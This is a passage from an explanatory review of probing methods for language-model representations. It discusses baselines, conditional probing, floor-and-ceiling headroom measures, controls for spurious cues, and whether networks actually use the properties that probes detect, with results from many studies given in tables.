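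Researchers using the Pareto method don't have to choose a single probe, but they still have to choose a measure of complexity. Limiting a probe's rank makes it unable to compute some functions, while penalising its nuclear norm only makes some functions less likely to emerge from training. How well a probe memorises shuffled labels measures its capacity under a particular training procedure. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of measure affects how much linguistic structure researchers find in a network, and they left open how complexity should be measured.

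## What should a probe's score be compared with?

The linear probe's 97.2% for tagging from ELMo's first layer would be impressive if the same probe scored 50% without ELMo, but much less so if it scored 96%. Researchers therefore compare such a score with a baseline. Their conclusions depend on the baseline, how much labelled data the probe gets, and how they make the comparison.

### Networks that have learned nothing

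Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained recurrent networks of similar design on four tasks: language modelling, translation, predicting the next sentence, and reproducing the input. They also included an untrained network with random weights. They used an MLP probe to predict two kinds of label from each network, the usual 45 part-of-speech tags and a set of 1,327 "supertags". A supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours, for example that a verb needs a subject on its left and an object on its right.

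When Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on all the labelled data, the best trained network was a bidirectional language model similar to ELMo. It beat the untrained network by only 3 points on part-of-speech tags and 8 on supertags. They then cut the probe's training data to 1%, about 400 sentences. The language model lost 2 points on part-of-speech tags and 9 on supertags. The untrained network fell below all the trained ones, and even below a table that gives each word its most frequent tag.

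Zhang and Bowman argued that an untrained network still mixes neighbouring words into each vector, in an arbitrary but fixed way. Given enough examples, a probe can work out which words are nearby and memorise which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a word a few positions away, choosing from about 1,000 moderately common words. The probes did this better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

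The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore cannot come from storing the neighbouring words better. The test shows that the untrained network held the information a probe would need to memorise word combinations, but not that the probe did memorise them. The collapse with 400 sentences is stronger evidence that it did, because few word combinations recur in so small a sample.

The 3-point gap therefore depends on both the network and the amount of labelled data. Anyone who reports a single gap should also report how many examples the probe was trained on, or measure how the gap changes as the data grows, as Voita and Titov's description length does.

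### What each baseline rules out

A context-free baseline predicts from the word alone, using either a fixed vector for each word or a table of each word's most frequent tag. If a probe does better on a network's representations, the information in the baseline cannot explain the whole score. But the network's training may not explain the rest, since an untrained network also mixes context into its representations.

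An untrained network provides that second check. If the probe does better on the trained copy, the improvement comes from training, though the comparison doesn't show what training changed. What the comparison measures also depends on which weights are random. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network had random word vectors, so the gap between it and the trained network includes whatever training adds to the word vectors. Hewitt and Manning's Proj0 kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so comparing it with ELMo measures only the effect of training the layers above them.

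A trained network can also score below an untrained one even when training has worked, because training can discard details that a random network happens to preserve. Conneau and colleagues found that untrained encoders beat many trained ones at tasks such as predicting which words a sentence contains.

### When subtraction misleads

The usual comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the representation's score. This works badly when the two inputs contain different parts of the answer.

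Suppose a text has 1,000 words, each a noun or a verb. For 900 of them, the word type settles the tag: 540 are always nouns and 360 are always verbs. The other 100 are words like "love", half of them used as nouns and half as verbs. Now imagine a representation that consists of a single number, which is 1 for an ambiguous word used as a noun, −1 for an ambiguous word used as a verb, and 0 for every other word. The best linear probes would score as follows:

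| Input to the probe | Unambiguous words correct | Ambiguous words correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 900 | 50 | 95% |
| Representation | 540 | 100 | 64% |
| Both | 900 | 100 | 100% |

The representation contains exactly the part-of-speech information that word identity lacks, so adding it to word identity raises the probe's accuracy from 95% to 100%. A probe given only the representation has to guess "noun" for all the unambiguous words and scores 64%. Subtracting the word-identity score gives 64 − 95 = −31 points, which wrongly suggests that the representation is worse than useless.

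### Conditional probing

In conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues turn the last row of that table into a method. They train one probe on the baseline *B* joined to the representation *R*, train another on the baseline alone, and take the difference:

Perf([*B*; *R*]) − Perf([*B*; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance. The 0 stands for a vector of zeros that fills the place of *R*, so that both probes have inputs of the same length. Any other constant would do. If performance is the negative of the average loss, the difference estimates

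I_V(*R* → *T* | *B*) = H_V(*T* | *B*) − H_V(*T* | *B*, *R*)

This is conditional V-information, the number of bits about the tag *T* that probes in the family V can get from the representation when they are also given the baseline. Subtraction instead estimates H_V(*T* | *B*) − H_V(*T* | *R*). The conditional value is higher by H_V(*T* | *R*) − H_V(*T* | *B*, *R*), which is the information about *T* that the baseline would add to the representation.

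If probes had unlimited computation, the two methods would agree for any representation from which one can recover the baseline. This is why Pimentel and colleagues could use subtraction for BERT and fastText. The methods can disagree for linear probes, because a layer may preserve a word's identity in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

In conditional probing, "beyond the baseline" means beyond what the chosen probe can extract from the baseline. Suppose a deeper layer only re-encodes the word so that a linear probe can predict its usual tag more easily. Conditional probing would show a gain, although the layer added nothing from the context. A positive result with linear probes therefore does not prove that the layer contains contextual information.

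Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on English text for five properties: coarse part-of-speech tags (17 of them), finer tags, dependency labels, named entities such as people and places, and the sentiment of a sentence. The baseline was each network's own context-free word vectors. For ELMo's two contextual layers, they found these gains, in bits:

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
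|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse tags, the difference between the layers shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of layer 2's apparent deficit was information that the word vectors could supply. Layer 1 still scores slightly higher, whereas selectivity was higher for layer 2. Differences of 0.01 bits mean little here, since the conditional value for sentiment on layer 1 is lower than the subtracted one. That would be impossible with ideal probes, because a probe can always ignore the baseline.

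The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, which has 12 contextual layers. The next table compares a middle layer with the last one. The middle layer is layer 4, except for sentiment, where it is layer 7 because sentiment is most accessible there. The values are differences between losses that Hewitt and colleagues report.

| Property | Subtraction: middle | Subtraction: last | Conditional: middle | Conditional: last |
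|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Dependency labels | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

Subtracting the baseline's score makes it seem that RoBERTa loses a fifth of its part-of-speech information between layers 4 and 12. Most of that loss disappears under conditional probing, and the value at layer 11 is still 0.224 bits. The later layers mainly lose information that the word vectors already provide, while the rest remains accessible almost to the last layer.

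For dependency labels, conditioning on the word vectors reduces the difference between the layers by about a quarter. For named entities and sentiment, Hewitt and colleagues found no change in the results. The sentiment score falls steeply in the later layers with either method, so the word vectors do not make up for what those layers lose.

### Baselines made from the text

A baseline can also come from outside the network. For example, a classifier that counts words in the original text can show how much of the answer can be predicted from the wording alone.

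*From Encoding to Generation (2026)* tested probes on ten emotions. A probe on the eleventh layer of a language model classified 63.6% of test cases correctly, 53 points more than a probe trained on shuffled labels (10.6%). But it scored only about nine points more than a classifier using only weighted word counts (54.6%) or a probe on the model's input vectors (54.5%).

Other recent studies use stricter controls. *Represented but misread (2026)* compares its probes with classifiers based on short character sequences, words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, or the average of the input vectors. *Excess Separability (2026)* uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training. The probe has to separate two sets of questions, so the study requires a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences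 between the sets. It also requires a control with random labels.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves (2026)* requires one of its probes to beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 points. A fixed margin does not carry over well to other datasets. If the word-count classifier scores 50%, 10 points is a fifth of the possible improvement, but if it scores 92%, no probe can pass because it would need more than 100%.

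### A floor and a ceiling

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, proposes to measure a probe's score relative to the range that was available. The floor is the best score that anyone could get from a stated set of simple inputs. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from everything the network received. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom, and reports

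share of headroom = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For numerical properties, the score is R², the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for. R² is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when the probe always predicts the average.

Garg tested the method on small transformers that combine the results of 32 scientific studies into one estimate. Each study has a reported effect and a sampling variance σᵢ², which measures its statistical noise. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the network does not receive. A good estimate weights study *i* by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from the spread of the reported effects.

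The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the reported effects. Garg could compute both exactly because he generated the data from a known formula. Garg then changed the data so that statistical noise outweighed the real differences between studies.

| Data | Floor | Probe's R² | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
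|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78 |
| Changed | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82 |

The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative, not because the representation was damaged. The probe still recovered about four fifths of the headroom. That share rose from 0.78 to 0.82, a change smaller than the variation between training runs.

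Headroom can shrink because the target depends less on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the inputs reveal less about that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Both happened here, and the lower ceiling accounts for about four fifths of the loss.

Although the share was stable, the largest network's prediction error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of a reference method that is given τ². Some of that increase was unavoidable because τ² had become harder to infer, but Garg did not calculate how much.

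Conditional probing alone would have suggested a worse representation, because the gain over the sampling variances, measured with linear probes, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Dividing that gain by the headroom, also estimated with linear probes, gave 0.95 both times. This is a good reason to use a ceiling when comparing different datasets. Using one makes no difference to Hewitt and colleagues' comparison of layers, because all the layers of a network have the same floor and ceiling on the same data.

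The share of headroom has the same weakness as subtraction. In the example with 1,000 words, the floor is 95%, the ceiling is 100% and the representation scores 64%, so its share is −31/5 = −6.2. Garg therefore defines a second version, in which the probe receives both the simple inputs and the representation. This version gives 5/5 = 1 in the example. With ideal probes, the second version is never lower than the first.

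### Geography, truth and users

Garg also applied floors to published probes of language models, including one trained on Othello moves. For most of these studies, nobody can calculate the ceiling. For example, a town's name reveals its location only to someone who already knows the town. So Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive share.

The floor also has a slightly different meaning here. It comes from classifiers trained on short sequences of letters or words, which in principle contain the same information as the original text. With unlimited computation and data, the floor would therefore equal the ceiling. In practice, the floor measures what a classifier without a pretrained model can learn from the probe's training examples. The headroom between floor and ceiling is what the language model might contribute through its knowledge or processing.

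Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) had trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people and works from their names. Garg calculated how well spelling alone predicts the same values:

| Names | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
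| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment titles | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone predicts a place's location surprisingly well, but at the scale of the world or the United States, probes on the language models do much better. In New York City, where many place names include a borough or a number, the probes do no better than a classifier that reads those clues. Their scores are therefore no evidence that the models have a map of the city, though they don't show that the models lack one. The comparison also puts the probes at a disadvantage, because the published probes were linear while the spelling baseline could use non-linear classifiers. The original study had already found that its probes did only slightly better than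 chance on boroughs left out of training.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a direction in Llama-2's representations that separates true statements from false ones. Within most of their datasets, wording predicts truth little better than guessing. The exceptions are two sets of statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, where a classifier based on word and letter sequences scores 97% to 99%. A probe's high accuracy within those two sets is therefore weak evidence that it has found a representation of truth.

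Tests on a different dataset are more informative, because clues in the wording rarely carry over. When trained on both number sets and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 49% and the probes scored 97%. When trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated translations, the wording classifier scored 50% and the probes scored 96% and 99%.

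The probes also did badly on some transfers. In one, training used only "larger than" statements and testing used "smaller than" statements. The wording classifier got every answer wrong because the clues it had learned now indicated the opposite answer. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 7%, so it had apparently learned much the same clues. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%, close to chance. The evidence for a general truth direction therefore depends on training sets in which such clues cancel out.

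Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes to read user attributes from Llama-2-Chat, scoring 98% on age, 94% on gender, 96% on education and 97% on socioeconomic status. A classifier given only the wording of the conversations scored 98%, 92%, 97% and 96%. The separate probes they used to steer the model's answers scored lower than this classifier on all four attributes.

Language models had written these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text revealed the attributes by design. The wording classifier partly learned the writing style of the model that generated the text. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy on the three attributes with available data fell to between 76% and 90%. High probe accuracy on such conversations cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat forms an internal representation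 of its users. Testing that would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

### Choosing and estimating the floor

The researcher chooses the floor, and that choice determines what the comparison measures. Comparing a probe with a floor based on spelling, for example, measures what the model adds to spelling. If the floor includes too little information, almost any probe will beat it, but no probe can beat a floor that includes everything the network received. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's score. Where there is no obvious choice, Garg recommends reporting a series of floors, each including all the information in the one before.

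The choice of floor hardly mattered in a chemistry example. Garg probed a network for two energy levels of molecules, using four floors that ranged from the list of atoms to a much fuller physical description. For one energy level, the floor rose from 0.38 to 0.39 and the probe's share fell from 0.71 to 0.69. For the other, the floor rose from 0.46 to 0.50 and the share fell from 0.86 to 0.82. The choice matters much more on Othello.

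Errors in estimating the floor matter most when there is little headroom. For entertainment titles, the 95% confidence interval of the floor is 0.05 to 0.28, but the 7B model's share stays between 0.71 and 0.78. For users' gender, the interval is narrower, from 0.89 to 0.94, yet a probe score of 0.94 gives a share of 0.45 if the floor is 0.89 and zero if it is 0.94. Garg advises comparing the raw scores directly when headroom is this small.

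A weak classifier also makes the floor too low, which makes the probe's score look better than it is. Underestimating the ceiling has the same effect. In the task with 32 studies, the ceiling estimated with linear probes was 0.63, but the exact value is 0.82. A linear probe on the network scored 0.60, which is 95% of the estimated headroom but only 73% of the true headroom.

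## Is the probe reading the property it is named after?

A probe that beats its baselines has detected something in the representations, but not necessarily the property it was trained to predict. In "The boy ate the apple", the object of "ate" is also something people eat, and it comes shortly after the verb. These facts usually go together in ordinary text, so a probe trained to link verbs with their objects could succeed by using meaning or position instead of grammar.

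A probe can also succeed by reading a property that is correlated with the one it is named after. This differs from memorising because the representation does supply the signal. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks cannot detect this problem. Knowing that a word means a kind of food does not help to predict a random label, so a probe that reads such categories of meaning can do well on the real task and badly on the control task, and will look selective. Conditional probing can detect the problem, but only if the researcher includes the correlated property in the baseline. That is easy for word identity and much harder for everything that context reveals about meaning.

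### Parsing nonsense

Linguists separate grammar from meaning with sentences like Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) built a test set on this principle and called its sentences "Jabberwocky", after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

They took nonwords that look like English from an existing database and added regular endings by rule to get 1,361 word types. Then they replaced words at random in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, a collection of annotated web texts, with nonwords of the same detailed grammatical category. For example, "The dogs chase a smaller cat" could become "The plounds frime a smeaver gleck". They left past-tense verbs and words like "the" and "of" unchanged, so the sentences kept a little of their meaning. They used the original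 sentences' trees as the correct ones.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences, the structural probe and the version that uses a parser's loss, which they called the perceptron probe. They tested both on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using 1,398 sentences in their ordinary and nonsense forms. They scored the structural probe by distance correlation and the perceptron probe by UUAS, the percentage of correct links recovered.

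For comparison, they ran the probes on each model's context-free vectors and on fastText vectors combined with BERT's vectors for word position. Two other baselines ignore the words. Path links each word to the next, and Majority builds a tree from the most common links in training sentences of the same length.

Both probes did worse on nonsense sentences with all three models. The perceptron probe lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average but still beat every baseline, and with BERT it scored 20.4 points above fastText with positions. The structural probe's lead was smaller to begin with. In distance correlation, BERT's advantage over the Majority baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 achieved by linking neighbouring words.

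The small leads over Majority show how much of a tree can be guessed from word position alone. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that five words can form only 125 trees if the links have no direction or label, and some of these trees are much more common than others. Adding directions and the treebank's 36 labels raises the number to over a billion, which makes the right tree harder to guess from position.

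"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" concluded that the probes rely partly on meaning and that earlier studies may have overestimated BERT's grasp of syntax. But it used too strict a standard, expecting a probe that reads only syntax to do equally well on the original sentences and the versions with nonwords. In "She eats pasta with a fork", "with a fork" belongs to "eats", while in "She eats pasta with a sauce", "with a sauce" belongs to "pasta". If nonwords replace the verb and both nouns, nobody can tell which word the phrase belongs to. Nonwords also remove grammatical facts about individual verbs, such as whether a verb takes an object. Even a perfect parser would therefore lose some points on this test, and how many is unknown.

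### Missing meaning or unfamiliar words?

The nonwords may also have disrupted the networks. BERT was never trained on "gleck", so it may compute poorer vectors for the whole sentence, including the real words. The probe could then still be reading syntax, but from vectors that encode less of it.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell made no claim about what the models encode, and acknowledged that the fall may reflect a weakness of the probes. They wrote that finding out would require training the probes on nonsense sentences too, but they had too few nonwords to do so. If a probe trained this way recovered the trees, the network must have encoded them without using meaning, and the original probe had relied on easier cues. If it failed, the reason could still be that the nonwords disturbed the network's vectors.

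Their method's handling of rare words makes unfamiliarity a more serious concern. These models split rare words into pieces, each with its own vector, and the probes received only the first piece's vector. The ending that marks a nonword as a plural or a participle will often be in a later piece. BERT and RoBERTa can pass this information back to the first piece, but GPT-2 reads from left to right and cannot. This may partly explain why GPT-2 did so badly.

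Diego-Simón and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side, since the predictability of words made little difference to their probes. In sentences they built, accuracy rose slightly when one of the two linked words was less predictable and fell slightly when the other was. They therefore expected probes to work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested links. The results count against the idea that any surprise disrupts the network. But the unexpected words were real words, so the results don't show what happens with strings of letters that are new to the network.

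### Neighbouring words inside a vector

Many probes receive only one word's vector, so researchers have argued that such a probe can't work out grammar from the rest of the sentence. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, challenged this argument by showing how much information about the surrounding text one vector contains. They trained MLP probes with 64 hidden units to identify the word one, two or three places away from a vocabulary of 8,282.

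A probe on the best layer of BERT-base identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. The best result was 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. On BERT's context-free vectors, accuracy for all these neighbours was between 6% and 12%. On ELMo's first layer, it was about 44% for the words on either side. Kunz and Kuhlmann regard these as cautious estimates, since a probe that predicts "walked" instead of "walks" is marked wrong but still has most of the information needed to predict grammar.

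They therefore proposed the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns its task only from the identity of the neighbouring words. They did not claim to have proved it, but they argued that anyone who reports linguistic structure in a representation should be able to rule it out, and that the usual comparisons don't. Control tasks and context-free vectors test what a probe can do without the neighbours. An untrained network does mix in the neighbours, but a trained one may store them in a form that is more useful to the probe.

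Restricting the probe did not settle the question either. For predicting dependency labels, the context-free vectors did better than BERT's sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples. If the sixth layer already encoded the grammar, one would expect its advantage to be greatest when the probe has few examples to learn from. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that a probe first learns easy cases, such as the link between "the" and its noun, for which a clear record of the word is enough. Such comparisons are also fragile. Joining ELMo's context-free vector to a copy of itself adds no information, but the doubled vector did better than ELMo's first layer with up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, both the single and the doubled vector reached about 73%, compared with 85.7% for the first layer.

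The hypothesis also offers another explanation for why part-of-speech tagging often works best on early layers and parsing on middle ones. BERT's early layers hold the clearest record of adjacent words, which matter most for tagging, and its middle layers hold the clearest record of more distant words. This pattern is consistent with the hypothesis, but it is only a correlation across layers.

Zhang and Bowman's untrained network was the best at storing neighbouring words but not at tagging, which counts against a strict version of the hypothesis. One reply is that trained networks store the context in a more useful form, but this makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A vector that records "a determiner on the left and a plural noun on the right" usefully summarises the neighbours, and many linguists would also call what it records grammatical information.

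### Predicting the vector from the properties

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual procedure. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the network's representation from known properties of the input. Its score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the representation that it fails to predict. To measure what one group of properties contributes, they remove it, retrain the probe and see how much the unexplained variance rises.

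Suppose all the properties together leave 60% unexplained. Removing the grammatical properties raises this to 62%, removing the word meanings raises it to 70%, and removing both raises it to 80%. Grammar then explains 2 points that nothing else explains, and meaning explains 10. The remaining 8 of the 20 points are shared, and the method counts them for neither.

Shen and colleagues used 100 hours of audiobooks and their transcripts, which gave them about 230,000 short slices of audio and about 180,000 word pieces. They applied the method to BERT-base and to three versions of the speech model wav2vec2: the original, one tuned to transcribe speech, and one tuned to recognise speakers.

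An ordinary probe on the original wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and with every class weighted equally. But removing speech sounds from the encoding probe's inputs hurt its reconstruction of the representation more than removing the speaker did, so the property that was easier to decode contributed less. The two measures differed most in the version tuned to recognise speakers, where speech sounds could still be decoded from the top layers but contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

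To separate grammar from vocabulary, Shen and colleagues represented vocabulary with context-free fastText vectors. A linear probe could predict the part of speech from these vectors with 62.8% accuracy, so grammar and vocabulary are correlated. Removing the grammatical properties still raised the unexplained variance in BERT and both speech models tested, even when the fastText vectors remained. Removing the fastText vectors raised it more. They concluded that these models encode syntactic information beyond what vocabulary explains.

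That conclusion depends on what counts as grammar. The experiment's syntactic properties included part of speech, dependency label and depth in the tree, but also the word's position and the number of words in the sentence. It removed all of these together, so some of the effect could come from position, which BERT receives as part of its input. Separating the effect of position from that of grammar would require removing position alone.

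The method's results also depend on how many numbers describe each property. When Shen and colleagues compressed the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vocabulary's contribution in wav2vec2 fell to 57% of its original size, and to 29% with 10 numbers. They therefore advise caution when ranking different properties, and trust comparisons of the same property across models more. Their regression can miss non-linear relationships, and like an ordinary probe it shows association, not cause.

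### Probes that fail on new texts

The usual held-out test set comes from the same source as the training set, so it contains the same correlations and cannot show whether a probe depends on them. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) compared such a test with one on new sources. The probes predicted language learners' proficiency from their writing, on the European scale from A1 for beginners to C2. The researchers merged the top two levels because nearly all the C2 texts came from only two of the corpora.

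The study used 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages: Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese. Five kinds of probe, three linear and two MLP, were trained on seven models that turn texts into vectors and have 0.3 billion to 8 billion parameters. A baseline used only text length, average sentence length and average word length. The score was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human rating and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

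| Test texts | Probes, average | Surface baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts from the same nine corpora | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| A corpus left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

On new corpora, the probes lost most of their advantage over three simple measures of length. The drop affected all kinds of probe and all sizes of model. The best result was 0.740 on familiar corpora and 0.520 on new ones.

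A probe could use many shortcuts in these corpora. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 were at level A2 or B1, so a probe that recognised Italian could nearly always get within one level of the right answer. One English corpus consisted of answers to a single essay question. The labels also differed in meaning, since some were the average of three raters' judgements, while those in one Portuguese corpus were the level of the learner's course. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan concluded that the probes had learned such features of the corpora instead of a general measure of proficiency.

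This is the most likely explanation for much of the fall, but not for all of it. If the raters of two corpora apply the scale differently, even a perfect measure of proficiency will disagree with one set of ratings. The baseline also fell, by 0.110 compared with 0.208 for the probes, although it has no information about topics. Because only English and Portuguese had two corpora each, leaving out a corpus usually meant leaving out its language, topics and raters at once. The experiment cannot show which of these the probes relied on, or whether a probe trained on better data could find a general representation of proficiency in the models.

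### Pulling two properties apart

Changing one thing at a time gives a clearer answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) did this within one treebank in *Test Harder than You Train*. They trained a part-of-speech probe on BERT-base using only words that carried their most frequent tag, then tested it on words that did not. Depending on the layer, accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than in the standard test, where it usually exceeds 95%. A probe trained on all the words also lost 11 to 35 points on the same test words, so these words were hard to tag even without the restriction on training.

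The training set matters as well as the test set. When every training word has its usual tag, word identity and part of speech predict the labels equally well, and the probe has no reason to prefer one to the other. In a second experiment, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained a probe to label dependencies between words at most two positions apart and tested it on links of more than four. It got at most 62% right, while a probe trained on links of all lengths reached 85%. The vectors therefore contained the information about long links, but the first probe had not learned to extract it. (Some relations rarely join nearby words, so it had also seen few examples of them.)

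To separate two properties, a test set must contain cases where they predict different answers. Suppose a probe is meant to find the subject of a verb but might just choose the nearest noun. Either method would pick "keys" in "The keys are big", but they give different answers for "The keys to the cabinet are big", an example from Diego-Simón and colleagues, because the noun nearest the verb is "cabinet". A probe could still find the subject there by grammatical number, since only "keys" matches "are". Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" removes that clue. When Diego-Simón and colleagues tested sentences of this kind, the probe made more errors if both nouns had the same number, so number seems to have helped it.

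A better test would use both nouns in both roles and both orders:

| Sentence | Subject | First noun | Nearest noun before the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys by the cabinets look big. | keys | keys | cabinets |
| By the cabinets the keys look big. | keys | cabinets | keys |
| The cabinets by the keys look big. | cabinets | cabinets | keys |
| By the keys the cabinets look big. | cabinets | keys | cabinets |

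A probe gets two of the four right if it always chooses the first noun, always chooses the nearest, or always chooses "cabinets" because cabinets are usually big. Grammatical number does not help. The only simple shortcut that works every time is to choose the noun that does not follow "by". To rule that out, the set would also need sentences like "The keys the cabinets hide look big", in which no preposition marks the other noun.

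## Does the network use what the probe finds?

Even when a probe beats every baseline and detects exactly the property it is meant to detect, the network may not use that property to produce its output. Barez and colleagues describe the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 as a catalogue of information present in networks' activations. Finding out which of this information the network uses requires other experiments, most of which involve intervening on the representations.

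### Properties that cannot help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a chosen property could not help with the task, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs in the MultiNLI dataset (out of 392,702) in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the three answers apart. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and the other with only singular objects.

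For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of MultiNLI, in which the property varied. An MLP probe then predicted the property from each network's sentence vectors. The table gives the probe's accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Tense: varied | Tense: constant | Subject number: varied | Subject number: constant | Object number: varied | Object number: constant |
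|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| Recurrent, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Recurrent, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the averaging network started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above 50%, and it was about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

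The constant sets were not perfectly constant, because an automatic parser had selected the sentences. Its tense labels matched those of the original probing dataset in only 89% of cases. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it from the network's vectors with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

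These experiments show that a property can be decodable even when training did not reward the network for representing it. They fall short of showing that the property has no effect on the output. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still answer differently if the tense changed, because nothing in training trained it to give the same answer regardless of tense.

### Syntax probes and tests of grammar

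If language models relied on the syntax trees that probes extract, one might expect the models with the best probe scores to make the fewest grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) looked for this relationship in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Christopher Manning, who developed the structural probe with Hewitt, is a co-author.

They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. They measured syntax with three probes: the structural probe, a variant that rotates the space and rescales its directions, and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on. Then they tested how well a straight line could predict a model's BLiMP accuracy from its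 probe score on the same grammatical sentences.

The fit, measured by adjusted R² (a corrected version of R² that can be slightly negative), was 0.05 for the structural probe, 0.04 for the variant and −0.03 for the third probe. None of the three relationships was statistically significant.

Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only anaphor agreement, which is whether a word like "herself" matches the noun it refers to, gave a significant result. The adjusted R² was 0.27 for the structural probe and 0.36 for its variant. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict the distance between two words' context-free vectors, which has nothing to do with sentence structure. The control probe's score was significantly related to BLiMP accuracy on irregular word forms, so a single such correlation is weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

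They also checked, for each sentence pair in four difficult sets, whether the structural probe had found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model had chosen the right sentence. In three of the four sets, for most models, one was right and the other wrong in 40% to 60% of pairs. The expected rate would be 50% if each were right half the time and the two were unrelated.

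Agarwal and colleagues concluded that targeted tests remain the best measure of a model's knowledge of syntax. Their results are good evidence against using probe scores to predict how well a model will handle grammar. They are weaker evidence about whether any particular model uses the trees, because two models could encode trees equally well and differ in how well they use them. The models' overall BLiMP scores were also similar, so there was little variation for a probe to predict. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions.

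### Deleting a property

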